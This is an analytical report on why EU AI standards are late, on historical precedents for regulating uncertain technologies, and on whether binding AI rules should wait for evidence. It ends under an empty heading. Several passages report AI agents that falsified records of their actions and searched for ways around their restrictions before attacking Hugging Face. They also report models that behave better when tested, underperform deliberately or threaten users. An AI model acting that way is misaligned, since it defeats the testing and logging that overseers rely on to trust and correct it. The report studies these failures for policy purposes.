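The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or law enforcement, by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of these standards with legal recognition. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists those on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias among the many still in development in July. According to the stage records in CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft on logging reached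 the enquiry stage 15 months late and the draft on cybersecurity 8 months late.

Smith attributes the delay to a tight timetable, complex subjects, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. The AI Act also contains requirements that no existing international standard covers. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. This decision gave the Europeans more control over the content but also meant they had to write more of it themselves.

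The committee also had other work, and it published competence requirements for professional AI ethicists before it finished its standard on risk management. In September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how the boards went further in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry vote was positive, and to leave the public's comments until the next version. A trade union that found a serious flaw during the enquiry might then have to wait for the second edition, while companies could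 already be using the first to show that they comply. EN 18286 still went to a final vote, even though the committee had the option to skip it.

Outsiders were already questioning how the committee worked when these shortcuts were taken. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received one from someone who had asked the Commission about the mix of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency in how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

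The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but the one on risk management will probably miss that date. Germany's public consultation on the draft did not close until November 11 (DIN, 2026). If the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC will adopt the standard around May 2027 and the Commission will recognise it in August. Skipping the final vote could bring both dates forward.

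### The postponed obligations

The late standards helped delay the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties was due to start.

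According to the regulation, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance. The original dates might therefore have had to change even if the standards had been on time.

Companies could legally have complied without the standards, because a harmonised standard is only one way to show that a system meets the AI Act. But each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements meant in practice, with no assurance that a regulator would agree.

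The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable in November 2025. The duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Digital omnibus on AI*. December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 were the latest possible start dates. The final text makes them fixed, as ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) explains.

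Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards arrive early. That may make little difference to stand-alone systems, because if the Commission recognises the risk-management standard in August 2027, a six-month wait would have run past December 2 anyway. Companies would also have only four months to apply the standard, so a further delay could recreate the problem the postponement was meant to solve.

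The postponement does not cover the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for those models. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would gain legal recognition in mid-2030.

### Faster routes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the drafting stage, which took the longest in Europe. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes how NIST gathers public input, writes a thorough "zero draft", and proposes it to a standards body, so that the formal process begins with an advanced text. Little consensus is lost, because the standards body can still change the draft and must still agree on it, but a zero draft has no authority of its own.

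It is too early to tell how much time this saves. NIST had a web page for the project by March 2025 and released its first full draft for comment in July 2026, 16 months later. That draft covers documentation for models and datasets, which is easier to standardise than a test for dangerous capabilities. NIST is also preparing a draft on testing, but plans a general framework that does not focus on specific methods.

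An official body can instead organise the drafting of a code of practice. The EU's code for general-purpose models took about ten months under the Commission's AI Office. Experts could revise the text after each round of comments without waiting for national institutes to vote. The Commission describes the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's research service notes that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance.

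Researchers can publish guidance without an official process. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts generic guidance from NIST, ISO and IEC for frontier developers. The first version came out in 2023 and an update followed in January 2025. The update added material on models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities, but listed AI agents as a subject for future versions. Even a small group that needed no votes couldn't cover everything in time, and developers don't have to follow its guidance.

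Industry can also write its own specifications and enforce them through contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that specialist bodies maintain detailed standards for AI agents, as Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894, did for electrical hazards. Insurers could give the standards some force without a new law by refusing cover to companies that fail to meet them. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Insurers also care mainly about losses they might have to pay for. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance won't cover the largest risks, such as loss of control, and suggest dedicated institutions and government support for those.

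### How far models advance during drafting

If time horizons double every d months, then over T months they grow by this factor:

growth = 2^(T/d)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, the older estimate, it doubles about 6.9 times in the 48 months it takes to write a standard. Models could then handle tasks 116 times as long by the time the standard appears. For a code that takes ten months, the figure is about 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7. At the newest doubling time of about four months, which Trout and colleagues also use, task length doubles 12 times in 48 months.

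| Process | Length | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard at the lower end of Meserole's range | 48 months | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
| EN 18286, from request to legal recognition | 41 months | 58-fold | about 1,200-fold |
| EU code of practice | 10 months | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Public enquiry alone | 12 weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

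If models can complete one-hour tasks at the start of a 48-month process, by its end they would complete tasks of about three working weeks on the slower trend and about two working years on the faster one. The faster projection is much less certain because it assumes that a recent rate will hold for four years.

The calculation also exaggerates how outdated a standard is when it appears, because drafters can keep updating the text as they work. EN 18286 reached the public enquiry less than a year before it gained legal recognition. Over that period, horizons would grow about threefold on the slower trend and sevenfold on the faster one. But a standard keeps ageing after publication, so a code written in ten months and never revised will eventually be more out of date than a slowly written standard that a committee updates every year.

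Some rules stay useful as models complete longer tasks. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, sets out a process for companies to follow throughout the life of a system, and it applies to a model with a one-hour horizon as much as to one with a one-month horizon. By contrast, a standard that relied on AISI's hardest simulated network to tell safe models from dangerous ones would have lost its value within months, once OpenAI's newest models began to beat that network every time.

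Process rules can still fail if they depend on something about the models that changes. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their actions, so a logging standard that let an agent write its own log would become less useful as that behaviour spread.

### Science, procedure or agreement

EN 18286 probably took so long mainly because it was hard to reach agreement and find enough expert time. The enquiry, votes and legal recognition together took less than a year. Missing science does not explain the delay either, since companies in other industries have used quality management systems for decades. More paid experts might have helped.

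Slow procedure matters more for logging, because recording what a system does is ordinary software engineering. A separate international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached consensus by late 2025, when Smith reported that its ballot was a few weeks away. It was still in development in July 2026.

Risk management needs agreement on values as well as facts. No experiment can show how much risk to people's fundamental rights is acceptable in exchange for a useful product. The European draft has each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk. This lets the committee finish without settling the question, but two companies could follow the same standard and accept very different risks.

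The science is the main constraint on standards for testing frontier models. Even if committees voted faster or hired more drafters, they would still lack a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. This problem would affect the testing sections of a harmonised standard for these models, but the sections on documentation and incident reporting could rely on existing methods. The Commission could request those sections now.

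## Have other industries adopted binding standards before the science was settled?

Regulators have often imposed safety rules while important questions about a danger were still unanswered. In the United States, rules for steam boilers and medicines came after people had died, while rules for nuclear power and genetic engineering came before either technology had visibly harmed the public.

| Technology | What prompted the rule | Early rule | Time between |
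|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Factory explosion, March 1905 | Massachusetts boiler law, 1907; national code, 1914–15 | About 2 years; about 10 years |
| Nuclear power | Congress opened the industry to private companies, 1954 | Federal radiation limits, 1957 | 3 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' public warning, July 1974 | Federal research guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Medicines: safety | Poisonous medicine, autumn 1937 | Federal law, June 1938 | About 9 months |
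| Medicines: effectiveness | Thalidomide birth defects, late 1961 | Federal law, October 1962 | About 11 months |

The last column makes some of these responses look quicker than they were. Boilers had been exploding for a century before 1905, and Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933.

### Steam boilers

By 1905 engineers understood that steam under pressure bursts a boiler too weak to hold it, but they were much less able to tell how much bad steel, corrosion or a hidden crack had weakened a particular boiler. Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the 19th century. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) notes that the damage was local and that nearly all the explosions received little national attention.

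In March 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. No state had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. After another factory explosion the following year, Massachusetts passed one. ASME began planning a national code in 1911 and published it despite opposition from manufacturers and railway managers. Invention & Technology's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* describes it as the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. The code became binding wherever a state or city wrote it into law.

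The code allowed for hidden weakness by requiring a safety factor of about 5. A boiler that operated at 100 pounds per square inch had to be designed to hold 500, so if an undetected flaw halved its strength, it would still hold 250. Engineers later reduced the factor to 4 and then to 3.5 as materials and inspection improved. Explosions became much rarer, but better steel and insurers' inspections also helped, so it is hard to say how much the code contributed.

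Boilers are a weak precedent for regulating ahead of the science. Engineers knew how to build safer boilers long before any state required them to, and most of the delay was in putting that knowledge into practice.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote a private nuclear industry and to regulate it. The Commission had little experience with power reactors and lacked basic data, such as how well steel would last inside one. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the technology was too new for universal standards, so the Commission judged each application separately. A company could start building while some safety questions were open, but had to settle them before it received an operating licence.

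This arrangement depended on the Commission being willing to refuse a licence, which was harder because it also had a duty to promote the industry. In 1956 its expert advisers had too little information to be confident that an advanced reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission granted a conditional construction permit anyway, partly because waiting might have delayed an important programme. The Supreme Court upheld its power to do so, according to the law journal article *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the public was unharmed.

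Regulators could not calculate how likely a serious accident was, so they used three principles that did not require a probability. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes them:

- **Design-basis accidents.** Engineers chose a set of severe accidents that every plant had to withstand.
- **Deterministic design.** They assumed bad conditions during those accidents and added generous margins.
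- **Defence in depth.** They placed several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, ending with a containment building.

The Atomic Energy Commission tried to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident in the 1960s. One contractor concluded only that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second method put the chance per reactor-year between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The Commission's staff judged both estimates useless, and the Commission drafted general design criteria in 1965 and 1967 without a reliable figure. The first systematic estimates came in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History of the NRC's Risk-Informed Regulatory Programs*.

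Regulators also had to allow for uncertainty when they set radiation limits. By the 1940s most scientists no longer believed that small doses were harmless, but they could not measure the harm. The Commission set the limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers. It calculated how much a plant could release by assuming that someone stood at the boundary fence every hour of the year. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases. When critics said the limits were too lax, the Commission could propose cutting permitted releases about 100-fold because many plants were already close to the lower level.

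The margins around the reactor itself proved less reliable. In the late 1960s companies ordered reactors of up to about 1,000 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to units of 200 megawatts or less. In 1966 experts realised that the molten core of such a large reactor might break through the containment building, which they had treated as the final barrier. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the original coolant. The test equipment was very different from a real reactor, but the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods they used to predict accidents.

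### A rule aimed at the wrong hazard

American regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of a dangerous loss of coolant was a break in a large pipe. On March 28, 1979, a much smaller fault nearly destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

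The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that regulators and industry were preoccupied with large breaks and neglected smaller failures, which are more common and depend more on the operators' judgement. It also found that there were so many rules that people equated compliance with safety. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, but the operators never received new instructions.

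The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to the same weakness. Its 1974 draft estimated the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times the one-in-a-million figure regulators had assumed. It attributed much of the risk to small leaks and human error. The study had serious flaws, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Even when a method is too immature to produce reliable estimates, regulators can use it to identify which risks to examine.

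However, the containment building worked. The reactor held 66 million curies of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, and less than 20 curies escaped. This is good evidence for defence in depth, because the barrier protected the public in an accident that the rules largely did not address.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists move genes from one species into the cells of another. In the early 1970s, researchers feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, although nobody had been hurt. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work go ahead under containment.

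Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued in 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through built-in gloves. They also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, for example because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed more containment, and the rules banned some experiments.

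The guidelines were mandatory only for institutions that received NIH funding, though other federal agencies adopted them too. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject by the end of 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Some states and cities made the guidelines mandatory, while companies elsewhere could choose whether to follow them.

These rules soon proved too strict. Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued them, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that the strain was harmless, but the revised guidelines did not take effect until January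 1979.

In the original guidelines, NIH promised frequent revision but set out no procedure for it. Officials therefore had to negotiate the process and the content at the same time, through public hearings, environmental reviews and two federal lawsuits. The new version relaxed containment requirements, exempted many experiments and included a procedure for further changes. After that, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

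Fredrickson and Talbot were both NIH officials and were judging their own agency's work. But the later relaxation supports their view that the guidelines overestimated the hazard. If strict containment had been the only thing preventing harm, harm should have appeared as NIH loosened it, but nobody had demonstrated any by 1983. Fredrickson still defended the original caution and argued that scientists should respond to an uncertain risk the same way next time.

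### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sold a new drug. Sales could begin if the agency raised no objection within a set time.

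The 1938 law proved valuable when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the application because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The law required the company to prove the drug was safe, so she could keep it off the market without yet knowing that it caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children in other countries were born with them.

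The 1962 law required a drug to have the FDA's explicit approval and substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it worked. Thalidomide's main fault was that it was unsafe, which a test of effectiveness would not have revealed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the thalidomide disaster gave his stalled bill the support it needed. After a crisis, legislators tend to pass whatever bill is ready, whether or not it addresses the problem that caused the crisis.

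The science of drugs was unsettled in 1962, but researchers had used controlled trials since the 1940s, so companies had a sound way to meet the new requirement even when nobody could explain how a drug worked. But good drugs have to wait for trials too, and patients who would have benefited lose out in the meantime.

### Whether binding rules usually follow harm

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They find that formal limits on risk often came surprisingly late, after an accident that drew public attention. The United States, for example, passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Today, regulators in all four industries expect companies to show that their products or operations are acceptably safe.

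Comparisons with other industries favour those that survived and now have mature regulation. They leave out technologies that early rules stifled and feared dangers that never needed a rule. Nuclear power and recombinant DNA show that rules can come before an accident, but the US government had unusual influence over both. It owned all nuclear technology until 1954, and NIH paid for much of the genetic research. Private companies develop frontier AI largely with their own money, so governments have less influence over them.

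### How far the comparison with AI holds

Engineers can set a safety margin by multiplying a pressure by five or dividing a radiation dose by ten, but AI capability has no comparable unit. A rule could require safeguards well before a model develops a dangerous skill, but a jump like the one in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws could cross that margin in a single release.

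Placing the burden of proof on the maker works only if the maker has a valid test. Unlike a boiler or a drug being tested, some AI models behave better when they are watched, and this weakens both safety cases and proposals for aviation-style testing. A regulator who applied the 1962 drug standard literally might have to reject every frontier model or accept evidence that does not establish safety. Refusal can still be useful when a developer has not run the valid tests that do exist, just as Kelsey could refuse an application with poor data.

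Containment carries over better, but mainly to the period before release. The bacteria in the 1976 guidelines were weakened and did not look for a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for ways around their restrictions before they attacked Hugging Face. Containment also ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. A boiler explosion harms people nearby, and a company can withdraw a drug, but a published model can spread worldwide and remain available permanently.

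AI also changes faster. The Atomic Energy Commission had years to investigate open safety questions while a reactor was being built, and it still fell behind. A utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963, and the plant began operating in 1969. In that time, the Commission approved construction of 38 larger reactors. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% from 1965 to 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. AI regulators may have only months between models, so they have even more need of a revision procedure that works from the first day, which the 1976 DNA guidelines lacked.

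Regulators can collect reports of minor failures before they have a unit of measurement or a perfect test. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an office to review operating data because it had learned that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and nobody had shared the information. AI regulators could likewise collect and review reports of incidents during testing, even those they cannot yet explain.

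Layered defences are also useful without a probability estimate, but only if the layers fail independently. In 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups. Layers of AI oversight that run on the same model could similarly fail together because they share blind spots.

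## Should binding rules wait for better evidence?

Most people on both sides of this question accept that the science of AI risk is immature. They disagree about which mistake would be worse, a bad rule that stays in force or a serious harm that a rule could have prevented. American authorities have made both mistakes. Their 1976 rules on recombinant DNA were too strict, and their first safety law for medicines came too late.

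Holden Karnofsky described the evidence dilemma in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in December 2024. The article gives his own view, not Carnegie's, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. He wrote that a mature understanding of the risks might take decades. To judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a regulator would want to know which attackers a model helps, with which weapons, and by how much. Karnofsky thought good answers might come only after models that clearly posed the danger already existed.

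Some people had concluded that AI development should stop until risk management matured, and others that regulation should wait until then. Karnofsky found both positions unrealistic if risk management would take decades to mature. He wanted companies to release safety policies with known gaps and then improve them, as they do with early versions of a product. Governments can't easily do the same, because every change to a law starts a new political fight, and even setting up an agency is hard to reverse.

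### The case for waiting

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (October 2026), a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious argues for waiting. The engineer accepts binding rules against failures that have a credible technical basis, but objects to rules that rest on conjecture about what AI might do. Such rules can turn a worry into a fixed constraint before anyone understands how the harm would happen or how large it would be. They can also restrict the experiments that would settle the question, prolonging the uncertainty that was used to justify the rules. Developers may also build their systems around a rule, which makes its effects harder to undo than the rule itself.

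Rules written early can easily require the wrong things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that when his company set itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, items that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list missed some of the largest risks. The 95% figure is his impression. Anthropic could rewrite its own list, but a binding rule would be harder to change.

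Even a well-chosen target can be hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. Using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline might count, or the ban might apply only if the agent also ran experiments and chose the best results. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI.

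The engineer also warns that rules can give false comfort, as the nuclear industry's many rules did before Three Mile Island. An AI certificate based on a test that models can detect could itself cause harm, because customers might give a certified model access they would otherwise have refused.

Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The audit would cost less than 0.01% of that, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but then the rules would not cover a small firm that builds or publishes a dangerous model.

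In a 2026 podcast, the Cato Institute's *AI*, the economist John Cochrane says that before regulating anything, governments should document a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He was answering the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, urging preparation for AI's economic effects. Cochrane thinks governments can respond to problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft. He argues that vague fears held back nuclear power for a generation, a loss people rarely notice because they can't see the power stations that companies never built.

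Cochrane's advice suits unemployment, his main subject, better than it suits catastrophic misuse. A government can start supporting workers after layoffs begin, but it can't recall a model whose weights are public. Cyberattacks also involve a market failure that is easy to identify. When criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, they harm patients who had no part in the decision to sell the model. Cochrane's warning about censorship is harder to answer. A regulator that approves models before release could use that power to control what they tell people about vaccines or elections, which is a reason to limit any such power to named dangers.

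### The case for acting early

A government that waits for evidence will then need more time to write the rule. The first European standard under the AI Act took 41 months. The engineer proposes an observatory, a body with access to data on how people use AI and to reports of incidents and near misses. It would report directly to authorities that can act quickly, if possible before anyone is hurt. This would work well for dangers with some warning signs.

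Some disasters follow a long run of success. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of these successes. Nine flights without a disaster could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

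The evidence lawmakers are waiting for also belongs largely to the companies they might regulate. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on its cause, according to Casper and colleagues. Companies may have a reason to avoid looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the other side in court. Investigating a risk may therefore create evidence against a company that could otherwise truthfully say it knew of no risk.

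Even published research gives a distorted picture, because researchers study what they can measure. They can easily detect openly prejudiced statements by a language model and train it to stop making them. The same model may still associate groups of people with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. A policy based only on existing evidence would address the open prejudice and miss these associations.

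Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation before. A doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy used similar language in 1990. Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same tactic in AI. They criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policies involving a strong commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies, and its proposed next steps were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met.

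The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a call for evidence, but not that every such call is an abuse. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. But for some AI dangers, such as loss of control, even researchers who badly want to find evidence have found little.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues resolve part of the dispute by separating two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents would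 produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 measures of this type, many of which require documentation from developers. Public authorities would receive the full documents and everyone else a redacted version. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would give unusually careless companies a reason to improve. Developers could also have to state whether they protect outside researchers who test their models. This protection matters because researchers often have to attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, and a company's terms of use may forbid that.

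Some object that all this is too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later, but they answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were needed.

Their argument is strongest for light duties such as registration, where a badly drawn threshold would mostly create unnecessary paperwork. It is weaker for independent risk assessments, which cost more and reveal little if the assessor has no valid test. But the engineer's observatory would need much of the same information, and companies have little reason to hand over unflattering data unless the law requires it. The two sides therefore disagree less about disclosure than their language suggests, though they still disagree sharply about rules that would block a model because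 of a danger nobody has yet observed.

Agreeing on a response in advance can narrow even that gap. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help novices make weapons may still agree on what a regulator should do if a sound test shows that it does. Sceptics could accept such an if-then rule because they would expect it never to apply, and supporters would avoid having to start a new political debate once the test had shown the danger.

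### Dario Amodei's change of position

In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, Anthropic argued against detailed rules. It called AI safety a "nascent field" in which best practices were still a matter of original research. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety framework, yet applying it to one product launch had exposed many ambiguities. The company feared that state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe.

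Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 proposed deterrence. According to an extract in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the letter asked lawmakers to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than decide in advance which precautions they should take. One reader found this particularly concerning. Deterrence is limited here because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and compensation can't reverse deaths.

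After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, 2024 that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relied on disclosure instead of what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Amodei thought SB 53 could have gone further, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

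In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why transparency came first. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for and reduce them. Detailed legislation was therefore likely to create pointless work and miss the most important dangers. Transparency would show the risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could then use that evidence to write precise rules. Amodei adds that few policymakers were willing to do more while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology.

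Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei now considers the risks real enough for binding tests. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability he says proves that AI models have become strategically important tools. He expects that biological risks may soon follow, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous systems. Under his proposal, companies would have to submit models above a computing threshold to independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

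Amodei's reasons for caution in 2024 concerned both the dangers and the methods for dealing with them. Mythos is strong evidence about the danger of cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that the methods have matured. The methods for dealing with cyberattacks largely have, but tests for loss of control still have to cope with models that recognise when they are being tested. His change of mind is therefore much better supported for cyberattacks than for loss of control.

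Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a large stake in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in August, when the debate over his proposals intensified. David Sacks, an investor who formerly advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that he was using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks said a "DMV for AI", named after the US offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting in long queues while China moved ahead. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller added that a ten-person start-up could not afford the testing, and that limits on open models would push customers towards companies such as Anthropic.

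Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or models below the frontier. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, agrees with him on regulation and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

A computing threshold would spare most start-ups, because few of them train very large models. Miller's complaint is stronger for a company that publishes the weights of a model near the frontier, since the threshold would cover it. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to have someone else set the thresholds and choose the testers. But people with no shares in the company also make its argument, so that interest is a poor reason to dismiss it.

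### A break-even illustration

A simple sum shows how much depends on the quality of the rule. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that acting now costs c, whether progress turns out to be rapid or gradual. In the rapid scenario, which has probability p, AI causes a loss L unless someone prevents it, and the rule averts a share e of that loss. In the gradual scenario the rule prevents nothing. Acting now is then worthwhile if

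p × e × L > c

The break-even probability is c / (e × L). The table shows it for losses of 10 and 100 times the cost of the rule.

| Share of the loss averted (e) | Break-even p if L = 10c | Break-even p if L = 100c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% |

If the loss is 10c and the rule would avert all of it, a 10% chance of the rapid scenario is enough to justify acting. If the rule would avert only 30% of the loss, the chance has to exceed 33%.

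Immature science lowers e because lawmakers can't require a valid test or a reliable safeguard that doesn't exist yet, and rapid progress in AI capabilities makes this worse. Suppose new evidence doubles p from 20% to 40% but also shows that models can evade the required test, which halves e from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected benefit stays at 1.2c because the lag in safety science has made the rule less effective as well as more urgent. If the test gives false assurance and so increases harm, e is negative, and no value of p can justify the rule.

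### Cheap and reversible rules

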